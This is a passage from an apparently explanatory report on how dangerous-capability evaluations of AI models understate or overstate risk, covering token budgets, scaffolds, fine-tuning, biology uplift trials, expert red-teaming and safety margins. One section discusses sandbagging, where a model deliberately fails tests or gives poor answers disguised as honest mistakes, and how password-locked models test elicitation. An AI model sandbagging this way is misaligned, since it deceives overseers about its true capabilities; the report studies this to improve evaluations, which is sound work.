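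Small token budgets distort results most on long tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent typically needs thousands of tokens for work that would take a skilled person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. The relationship is loose, and AISI has tested it only on hacking and software engineering. But it means that a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and they then appear in the results as failures. The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested finished it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

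The same limit affects the "time horizon", a common measure of AI progress. AISI defines it here as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated horizon of the best models on its hacking tasks rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours. For models released over the previous year, the upward trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A developer that kept the same modest budget from one model to the next would understate each new model's capability by more than the last one's.

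AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit in some of its published measurements. It explains that without the limit, models solve so many of the tasks that the horizon becomes impossible to calculate. The limit is reasonable for comparing models with one another but poor for ruling out a capability. AISI acknowledges that the limit and the simple scaffold it uses understate what models can do.

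### Where more computation did not help

Hacking may be an unusually favorable case. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team at AISI, tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Every model used the same scaffold and made five attempts at each task under each set of rules. The study compared scores at the budget that published evaluations usually allow with scores at a larger budget.

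| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Increase in budget | Average gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 |
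| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times | 0.3 |

The error margins on the two large gains are almost as wide as the gains themselves. FrontierMath contributed only twelve problems, and newer models may have seen some of them in training.

Computation still matters in software engineering, where the gains were small but the usual budgets were already large. When AISI instead measured the effect of going from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25%. On HealthBench, 625 times the usual budget made almost no difference. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra computation helps when a model can search, run something, see that it failed and try again, whereas a medical conversation gives it nothing to run. They also say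 that the scaffold or the automated grading may have hidden a gain.

None of these benchmarks covers pathogens. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, provides some older evidence on biology. Anthropic varied how long the model could think on four sets of questions about laboratory skills, and longer thinking improved the score on only one, which asked it to find errors in lab protocols. Graders of a separate set of 33 questions about biological weapons noticed that thinking often didn't lead to a better answer. The model had no search or bioinformatics tools on the laboratory questions, so these results are weak evidence of what a well-equipped agent could do. Even so, biology scores may not rise with budget the way AISI's hacking scores did.

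Even within cybersecurity, the effect of spending more depends on the type of work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares Cybench, where the model attacks, with BOTS v1, where it investigates an attack as a defender would. Success on Cybench rose with spending because a larger budget let the model run more commands and gave it more chances to recover from mistakes. On BOTS v1, more expensive runs did not reliably score higher, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the best result at a comparatively low cost.

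In that comparison, each model completes one long run, and the researchers then calculate what it would have scored if they had stopped it earlier. This removes random variation between separate runs, but the model can't plan around a limit that is applied only afterwards. METR used the same shortcut in 2024 and said it would like to test agents that are told their budgets. A model told that it had only a million tokens might skip some exploration and score higher than the curve suggests, in which case the comparison would overstate the benefit of a larger budget.

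### More attempts, and being told which ones failed

The AISI team also let models submit more than one answer within a run. The gain over the first submission alone ranged from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam. In half of the runs, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was right, while in the rest it learned only that the answer had been saved.

Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25 points with feedback and 9 without it. Whether testers should provide feedback depends on the attacker they have in mind. A test with feedback is realistic for someone writing an exploit, who finds out at once whether it works. But someone following a model's advice on growing a virus may wait weeks for a result and then not know which step went wrong.

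The scoring has a similar problem. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was correct, even when the model had no feedback and later replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Scoring only the first or the last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. A real user would have to pick out the correct answer, although a small trial suggested that another model could often do some of that work.

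Allowing several attempts instead of one can change a published result a great deal. For one model, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only evaluation of AI research ability. When it recalculated the score to allow multiple attempts, the score rose to about 0.72.

Testers with a fixed number of tokens can also divide them among separate runs. Using ten runs instead of one raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. The common practice of making many brief attempts therefore works well for some tasks but gives models too few tokens per attempt for others.

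### Scaffolds and fine-tuning

Some scaffold changes have had much larger effects than METR found in 2024. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the computations in published scientific papers, Claude Opus 4.5 was about twice as accurate with one scaffold as with another. METR's result would suggest only modest gains for a recent, heavily post-trained model like this one.

A specialized scaffold can make an even bigger difference, though it works in fewer settings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of Anthropic's four ordinary network-attack challenges, even with 30 attempts at each. Anthropic also gave the model Incalmo, a scaffold that handles the low-level steps of an attack while the model chooses the high-level ones. With Incalmo and five attempts per network, the model extracted all the target data in two of three simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers. These were different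 challenges, so the comparison isn't controlled, and according to Anthropic the scaffold did not work outside those scenarios. But an attacker targeting one kind of network could build a similar scaffold for it.

*Cyber-Zero* (2025) measured the effect of fine-tuning on Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model whose weights anyone can download, using a public set of hacking challenges, NYU CTF Bench. Without extra training, the model solved 2.0% of the challenges with one attempt and 3.0% with two. After fine-tuning on synthetic records of agents working through such challenges, it solved 7.7% with one attempt and 9.6% with two, and it solved more than the original model at every number of attempts up to five.

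Fine-tuning nearly quadrupled the score, while a second attempt added a point or two. The final score was still low, and a model that starts near zero may have more to gain from training than a strong one. Still, a test without fine-tuning would have missed most of the performance that *Cyber-Zero* got from this model.

### When two teams tested the same model

The experiments so far were deliberate comparisons. A few accidental ones suggest how large the elicitation gap can be in a developer's own evaluations.

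RE-Bench is METR's set of research engineering tasks, scored so that the solution the model starts from gets 0 and an expert's solution gets 1. On four of these tasks, Anthropic measured 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 for the previous model, widely known as Claude Sonnet 3.6. METR had earlier measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same four tasks. The two teams' scores for Sonnet 3.6 differed by 0.30, about ten times the 0.03 difference Anthropic found between the two models.

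Anthropic writes in the system card that its scores are "not directly comparable" to METR's because of differences in internal infrastructure, which it planned to reduce. It had also modified the tasks, and the two teams may have counted attempts differently, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole 0.30 to weak elicitation. Whatever the cause, a model that the card shows a quarter of the way to an expert could have scored half of the way if another team had tested it.

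The discrepancy probably didn't change Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had not crossed the autonomy threshold. That finding rested mainly on longer software engineering tasks, of which the model passed 23%, below the 50% mark. If RE-Bench had been the deciding test, the result could have depended more on which team ran it than on which model was tested.

In a more extreme case, Meta ran cybersecurity tests and concluded from low scores that its model lacked dangerous capabilities. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. No one has shown that the model was dangerous, and a perfect score on those exercises falls far short of showing that it could carry out a serious attack. Meta's conclusion may well have been right, but its argument was wrong because the low scores reflected how it ran the tests. The perfect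 score doesn't establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities either.

### When the model holds back

In all these cases, the set-up limited a model that was presumably performing as well as it could. A model that sandbags deliberately performs below its ability even though it has the tools and tokens it needs, so more computation may not raise its score. If it fails on purpose with 5 million tokens, it can do the same with 50 million, and its flat curve will look just like that of a model that has reached its limit.

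Early signs that a model is holding back can also look like ordinary failures. METR's list of spurious failures includes agents that give up with plenty of tokens left, or do part of a task and suggest that somebody else finish it. These may just be bad habits from training. Testers would try further training on similar tasks in either case, so they can start without knowing the cause, but they need a way to tell whether the training worked.

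Researchers can test an elicitation procedure on a model with a known hidden ability. They train a copy of a model to perform well only when the prompt contains a secret phrase, and to answer like a weaker model otherwise. They then give it to an elicitation team that doesn't have the phrase. METR recommends using such "password-locked" models to check its own procedure.

Because the researchers can unlock the model, they can calculate how much of the hidden ability the team recovered. Suppose the model solves 14 of 20 exploit-writing tasks with the phrase and 2 without it. If the team gets the model to solve 11 without the phrase, the team has recovered 9 of the 12 missing tasks, or 75%. A team that recovers only 20% should not place much trust in the low scores it measures on other models.

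How well the team does will depend partly on what it has to train with. If it has correct solutions, it can fine-tune the model to imitate them. If it can only grade the model's own attempts, it has to reward the better ones and hope they become more common, which can't work on a task where the model never makes a good attempt. The second situation is more likely for tasks at the very top of human ability, where few people can write the solutions. As Clymer pointed out, a model that learned to hold back by itself may also not respond to training the way a deliberately locked one does.

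A model might also hold back because it objects to the work, since dangerous-capability evaluations include tasks like writing an exploit. In the biology tests of Astra described earlier, OpenAI could see refusals and corrected for them by counting each one as a right answer. It has no such correction for deliberately poor answers that look like honest mistakes, so the adjusted score wouldn't reveal whether Astra gave any.

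To look for this, testers could present the same exploit task once as an attack and once as a repair job for the software's owner. A large difference in scores would show that the lower score was not the model's limit. A small difference would be less informative, because models may recognize either version as a test and adjust their behavior.

### Which methods close most of the gap

The biggest gains came from fixing problems that kept the model from working properly. GPT-4's score rose from 5% to 30% after OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and act as an agent, and scores on Meta's tests rose from 5% to 100% in the rerun. These figures come from different models and tasks, so they can't be ranked precisely. But skipping basic fine-tuning or using a poor scaffold is likely to lower a model's score by more than extra tokens could raise it.

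After that, the best use of effort depends on the domain. For hacking, the strongest evidence supports giving each attempt a larger budget. On expert questions, several attempts with feedback helped more. There is less evidence on fine-tuning strong models, mainly because outsiders rarely have the access to try it. Combining these methods may reveal more capability than any one of them alone, but few published experiments vary them together.

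McFadyen and colleagues considered a model to have leveled off if, at the largest budget tested, its score was rising by less than 1 point for every tenfold increase in tokens. On AISI's short hacking tasks, none of the ten models had leveled off at 50 million tokens. On TerminalBench, none of the six had at 10 million. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, while the later ones generally continued to improve.

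Models can also benefit from more than 100 million tokens. MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI, asks a model to rebuild existing software from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on it to make progress that earlier models could not. AISI paid an average of $10 for attempts with a 50-million-token limit, and at that rate a billion-token run would cost at least about $200. That is expensive for routine testing of hundreds of tasks, but cheap for an attacker who has only one target.

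Some of the curves may also be flat because of how the experiment was run. The AISI team stopped a run once the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, more than 90% of the unsolved runs without feedback ended this way, with tokens left unused. A different scaffold might have led the model to try a new approach. METR's elicitation was also limited when it tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in 2024. Neither model did better than the best public model METR had already evaluated, but METR still couldn't confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities.

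AISI is now trying to define a "minimum informative budget", large enough that increasing it further would not let a model solve harder tasks. This would be better than picking a round number, but it checks only one kind of effort. On HealthBench, all six models' scores had leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, but splitting a larger budget among ten separate runs and counting the best one raised the average score from 0.50 to 0.78.

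## Trials with people and expert judgement

Extra tokens and better scaffolds can raise the lower bound on what a model can do, but they don't establish a lower bound on harm. Someone who wants to release a pathogen also needs materials, equipment, practical skill and enough judgment to notice when the model is wrong. If one of these is missing, there may be no harm, however well the model scores.

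CSIS describes the problem as a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. The rungs are the actor's resources, such as money, staff, expertise and materials. An AI model adds some rungs but not others, so the same model could be enough for a well-equipped laboratory to reach the gate while a novice remains far below it.

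OpenAI's High threshold in biology and Anthropic's CB-1 both concern what people could do with a model's help, but most of the tests used to decide whether a model has reached them assess the model alone. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's newest flagship scored about 61% on virology troubleshooting questions, nearly three times the expert baseline, but the test did not require anyone to use the answers.

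### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial directly measures how much an AI model helps people with a task. Researchers recruit people who resemble the actor in the threat model and set them all the same task. Some are given the AI model, while the rest have only the resources they would have anyway, and the researchers compare the two groups' results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in a physical biology lab, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025.

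The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Active Site gave them all four hours of training in using AI models, then randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 people in the control group could use search engines, textbooks and YouTube, while a firewall blocked AI tools. The other 77 had the same resources plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off.

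Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five lab tasks, which used safe materials but resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to pick the right supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff measured each sample against fixed criteria without knowing which group it came from. Active Site registered its main measure, the share of participants who completed all three core tasks, in advance so that it couldn't choose a more striking one afterwards.

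Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

### What "no significant effect" leaves open

The ratio of those two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If the control group's 6.6% is about right, the top of the interval corresponds to a success rate of roughly 17%. A developer could truthfully report that the trial found no significant effect, even though it did not exclude an effect large enough to get ten more novices in every hundred through all three tasks.

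The interval is wide because only nine people succeeded. Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other results from the trial lean toward some benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

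They take the top of that range as evidence against effects larger than 2.6-fold. This comes closer to ruling something out than most capability tests do. But they ran the pooled analysis after seeing the low success rates, and it applies only to a typical single task, mid-2025 models and these users.

Smaller trials leave even more uncertainty. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no lab experience to get harmless bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five participants with ChatGPT o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in the AI group's favor would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck,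 which probably narrowed the gap.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost nobody in the control group can finish, since AI has little room to help if most people succeed without it. The Active Site trial shows the risk in that advice, because its core tasks were so hard that almost nobody in either group finished, and the main result became nearly uninformative. Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the one before, which deals with this problem better.

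### Larger effects on paper

The effects are much bigger when the task needs only a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between AI and internet-only conditions so each served as their own control. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did coding and design tasks, usually one each, in a single condition.

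Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, a large effect of about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Odds compare successes with failures, so a 5% success rate is odds of 5 to 95.

Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

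On one virology task, novices with AI did no better than the control group (0.53 against 0.58). Everyone who attempted it had the published paper explaining the key method, which may have left the AI little to add. Uplift is relative to what people already have, so it will be smaller in a trial where the control group has unusually good resources.

In other written trials, models also helped both non-experts and people with training. According to CSIS, AISI found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. In Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4.5, PhD-level participants did 1.97 times as well on a virus-reconstruction task with the model as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, PhD biologists scored 0.64 with a model and 0.37 without, but graders considered none of the plans fully viable.

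### Why scores can overstate the danger

The novices in the Active Site lab trial and the written study had access to several of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. By early 2025, o3 was outscoring 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet the top of the lab trial's interval is close to the bottom of the written study's (odds ratios and ratios of success rates are similar when success is rare), so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The kind of task probably explains much of it.

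A model's own score is neither a lower nor an upper bound on what a person will achieve with it. On one molecular biology benchmark in the written study, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices using models scored 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%, but a few participants had found questions from that exam posted online, which may have helped them.

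Some parts of lab work are also hard to convey in text. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. While preparing the Los Alamos study, researchers found that an earlier version of ChatGPT often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, acknowledges that benchmarks built on images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary experiments, which can fail or give conflicting results.

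Even the lab trial gave participants easier conditions than an attacker would face. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks, and never asked anyone to combine the steps into one project. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and specialists about the trial, and later asked them to suppose that a repeat found a fivefold effect from AI. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. They evidently thought most of the obstacles to causing such an outbreak lay outside the tasks in the trial.

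### How much of the barrier is manual skill

Tacit knowledge is the usual explanation for the gap between written answers and lab results. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people overrate it as a barrier. They estimate that manual techniques such as pipetting take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, while learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

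The many students and amateurs who learn lab work every year are weak evidence about someone working alone, because most students have teachers. The Active Site control group is better evidence. Without a teacher or AI, 55% of its members mastered cell culture, a task that the researchers had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and lab notebooks to study the AI group's attempts to assemble DNA, which begin with choosing the right pieces on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many of the 56 had ordered wrong pieces along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

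By the new count, only 29 people went into their last attempt with a workable combination of pieces and method, and 12 of them succeeded. The other 31 had a combination that could not work, whatever their manual skill. The 41% success rate among the 29 may overstate how well novices in general would do, because the people who chose correctly could also have been the most able. Still, it suggests that bad advice from the models caused much of the failure. This is much less reassuring than if the cause had been a lack of manual skill, since developers can improve the advice.

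### Why trials can understate it

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle poorly written prompts better. The trial ended in August 2025, and Active Site published the results in February 2026. The trial's null result therefore applies to models that developers have since replaced.

The participants may not have got the most out of the older models either. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing culture might have helped the model diagnose it. More training in prompting could have improved the results, but there is little evidence for this, since people who used the models more or uploaded more images were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Participants also had only about 156 hours in the lab and could not study at home, whereas a determined attacker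 could work for months and use specialized tools built on top of the model.

Safeguards can lower the results too. In a 2024 trial by RAND, participants used public versions of the models and ran into refusals. Safeguards seem to have mattered less in the written study, where 89.6% of the AI group gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. A trial run with safeguards active measures the product as released, so it can't support a claim about what the model could do if someone stole or jailbroke it.

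Large trials are also too slow to run before each release. Four frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was in progress, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026). The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year. The co-author proposes running a trial about every six months to check what benchmark scores mean in practice, and relying on benchmarks for each model released in between. Like Clymer's plan for repeated evaluations, this works only while the developer keeps control of the model's weights.

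### Expert red-teaming

A developer with a few weeks before a release is more likely to ask specialists to probe the model. In expert red-teaming, the specialists play an attacker or an attacker's adviser, follow up on promising answers, and rate how much the model helped. Because they can change direction as they go, they reach steps that no benchmark covers and see how the model behaves when its plan goes wrong.

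In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that its experts found the model excellent at mastering the literature and combining ideas from different fields. They also found that it invented citations, miscalculated quantities and proposed over-optimistic plans that it later had to withdraw. Sometimes it identified a scientific flaw in a request but carried on regardless, which a multiple-choice test would be unlikely to reveal.

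The ratings are still opinions, often from very few people. The red-teamers who steered the model toward attack scenarios also graded those scenarios, mostly as feasible, and Anthropic could not test whether the designs would work. The company's trials with people were also small. Seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet, so one unusually strong or weak person in the smaller group could have changed the comparison. For biology, five teams of three reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but on scrutiny every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic gives the teams' own ratings for this trial but no control-group result.

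A separate exercise gave the strongest sign of CB-2 ability. Six biologists with PhDs, each working with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to design a defense against a crop disease. Two of the three teams led by generalists beat all three led by plant-disease specialists, though with only six teams this would happen by chance one time in five. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but no team worked without AI for comparison.

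OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to system card passages in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). Two leading experts in pandemic science tried to draw dangerous ideas from a version without safeguards and reported that it "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation." The finding is somewhat more credible because Anthropic's reviewers had likewise found few novel ideas in Mythos 5.

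But OpenAI had told the two experts to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as an adversary without specialized knowledge would. Their verdict is therefore weak evidence of what a specialist could get from the model with more effort. OpenAI withheld the details for safety reasons, so other experts can't check whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

Rating uplift also requires an expert to estimate how people would do without the model. The survey by Parry and colleagues suggests that this is difficult. The median virologist expected 30% of the Active Site control group to complete the core tasks and 40% of the AI group. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, expected 8% and 16%. The survey included only 17 virologists, so the difference between their forecasts and the superforecasters' is uncertain. But the virologists' medians imply that AI would raise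 success by a third, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. The virologists' main error was about what novices can do without AI, which experts have to guess when a red-team exercise has no control group.

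## What happens to capability after the test

Testers stop adding to their set of methods, T, when they finish testing, but the set available to a threat actor, A, keeps growing as people publish new tools and computation gets cheaper. A finding of "not crossed" therefore gets weaker over time unless someone repeats the tests. A passed test stays valid, since a model that wrote an exploit in March can still write it in September.

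A small change outside the model can let it do more after the test, even if its weights stay the same. In the password case, one attempt failed because the model's script crashed on a spreadsheet in an old format. If a volunteer later publishes a library that reads that format, the model may open the file on its first try.

### How a released model gains ability

New scaffolds and tools are probably the easiest way to increase a model's capability after the test. They don't require access to the weights, and once someone shares a good scaffold, everyone else can use it.

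Inference budgets can grow without any new invention. If token prices fell by 90%, the roughly $10 that AISI paid for a hacking attempt of up to 50 million tokens would cover up to 500 million, a little over three doublings of the budget. Developers also change ordinary users' budgets. In August 2026, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users a slider that sets how much effort GPT-5.6 Sol puts into a response.

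Users can fine-tune some models through the developer's service, where the developer can inspect the training data and refuse a job, but anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it without asking. People can also combine models, for example by having a stronger model plan the work or write training examples for a weaker one. A model's abilities can therefore grow when a different company releases a stronger one.

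Finally, the developer may update the product without changing its name. The August release of GPT-5.6 Sol replaced an older model in ChatGPT, while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, kept running the July release. OpenAI tells the two apart by month and treats both as High in cybersecurity and biology. A user who reads that "GPT-5.6 Sol" passed or failed a test has to check which release was tested.

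### Why open weights never stop being exposed

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can retest it and then restrict or withdraw it. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can still retest the model, but it can't restrict or withdraw the copies other people have downloaded. A "not crossed" finding for an open model therefore has to hold against every method anyone develops while copies exist. No test can establish that, and a margin can only make it more plausible.

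The danger may not grow forever, because defenders patch software and screen DNA orders, and attackers will eventually have better models to choose from. But the developer can't control whether the defenses improve faster than the methods.

Keeping weights closed also helps only for a limited time, because other developers catch up. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Epoch AI, 2026) cites estimates by AISI and Irregular that the open-weight model GLM 5.2 falls between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. Those two models came out four to seven months before GLM 5.2. Epoch AI is reluctant to assume that this lag will hold, because the newest closed models improved by an unusually large amount.

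### How large the gains are

Tom Davidson and colleagues made an early attempt to measure such gains on a single scale in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining* (2023). For each enhancement, they estimated how much more computation a developer would have needed in the main training run to get the same improvement. Most of the enhancements they surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

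These figures are now mostly of historical interest. They come from published results on older and weaker models, and people tend to publish the techniques that worked. Each figure also applies only to particular tasks, so two fivefold gains don't multiply into a twenty-five-fold one. In an experiment with GPT-4 a few months later, METR found much less room for improvement once OpenAI had trained the model to act as an agent.

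A recent example is Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. It scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed to be hard for AI, at $0.81 per puzzle. Less than three weeks later, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified a score of 54% for the same model at about $31 per puzzle, using a scaffold from the startup Poetiq that had the model check and revise its answers. Solving puzzles is very different from working with pathogens, and this gain may be unusually large. But Google had no part in the work and could not have included the scaffold in its own tests.

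Clean before-and-after measurements like this are scarce, partly because of how developers report scores. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the scores for older models come from recent versions of those models and may differ from those published at launch. A change in score could come from a product update, a different test set-up or chance. The nearest substitute is to vary the method at a single point in time, as AISI did with token budgets.

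More often, the figures people quote compare a model with its successor. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* gives OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag hacking challenges as 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. The 49-point rise in three months doesn't show that GPT-5 improved. To learn whether it had, OpenAI would have had to run GPT-5 again in November with the tools available then.

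The two kinds of gain call for different responses. A successor model gets its own tests before release, so its improvement doesn't undermine the finding on the older model, but nobody should apply that finding to the successor. In February 2026, OpenAI argued that it didn't have to apply certain extra safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex because the model had not shown long-range autonomy, the ability to work through long tasks without direction. By July, other OpenAI models were working for days without direction.

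### Safety margins and retesting rules

A safety margin has to cover any capability that the developer and outsiders will add to a model before the next test, so more frequent testing allows a smaller margin. Early safety frameworks quantified this link, mostly in "effective compute", training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

| Policy | Retest after growth in effective compute | Retest after time | Margin |
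| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | 3 months | 6 times effective compute |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 4 times | 6 months' worth of better fine-tuning and elicitation | No fixed size, but staff forecast gains until the next round |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | An early warning set below the threshold |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No fixed amount | No fixed period | No fixed size |

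Anthropic's original rule was the easiest to check. If a model scored just below the trigger, its training computation could grow fourfold before the next scheduled test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. But an enhancement worth a fivefold increase in training computation, which was ordinary by the 2023 estimates, would have far exceeded that margin. Testing every three months was supposed to catch such gains, and Anthropic also intended to fine-tune models before testing them. The 2024 version doubled the interval to six months and replaced the fixed margin with an informal forecast of how much results would improve before the next round. A forecast can adapt to new evidence, but an outsider can't easily tell whether it was too optimistic.

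Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) includes early-warning evaluations with an alert level, meant to be triggered when a model might reach the danger level before the next round of tests. This is a sensible way to define a margin because it ties the margin to its purpose. However, the company has to know how fast the model could improve between rounds to set the alert correctly. The 2025 version of the framework kept the alerts but replaced the fixed testing intervals with a commitment to test regularly.

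OpenAI's framework ties testing to events. It calls for tests of every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, of internal agents that substantially advance the state of the art, and of existing models when their conditions of use change significantly, such as when OpenAI releases the weights. It also covers updates and distilled models that show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". OpenAI promises to monitor the field for better methods developed elsewhere and to reassess its evaluations "as needed".

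The footnote that ordinarily exempts models derived from one below High is therefore more important than it looks. The exemption seems reasonable for compression, which usually reduces ability somewhat. It is harder to defend for fine-tuning, which helped make GPT-4 a far better agent in METR's tests. The framework also doesn't specify the baseline for a "significant" increase. Five updates of 4 points each would add 20 points, though each would look minor compared with the previous version.

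### Choosing a margin from a measured gain

Suppose a developer believes that danger begins when a model can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and needs a lower score at which to act. To set that score, the developer uses METR's result for GPT-4, where about a year's worth of scaffold improvements added 8 points, with a plausible upper end of about 16.

Subtracting 8 points gives an action level of 42%. If the true gain is as likely to be above 8 points as below, that margin will be too small about half the time. Subtracting 16 gives 34%, which is safer but flags more harmless models. A model that scores 40% needs stronger safeguards only if the action level is 34%.

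More frequent testing can make up for a smaller margin. If gains arrive evenly over the year and the developer retests every six months, it has to cover only half of the 16 points, and 42% becomes defensible again. This works only if the developer can still act on the second test, so it doesn't help with open-weight models.

A gain in points also doesn't transfer to other parts of the scale. If danger begins at 10%, subtracting 16 points gives a negative score. Working with the odds of success is better. Going from 30% to 46% roughly doubles the odds. Halving the odds at 10% gives an action level of about 5%, and halving them at 50% gives 33%, close to the earlier answer.

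Even the larger margin would have been too small for Gemini 3 Pro's 23-point gain. Its starting score of 31% would have been below the 34% action level, and the gain would have taken it past 50%. The developer could cover that case too by lowering the action level to 27%. Whether it should depends on how often such jumps happen on dangerous tasks, and there is too little data on single models to say.

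### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of OpenAI's models doing more than one would expect from a recent finding. The finding and the break-in mostly concern different models, so the comparison requires caution.

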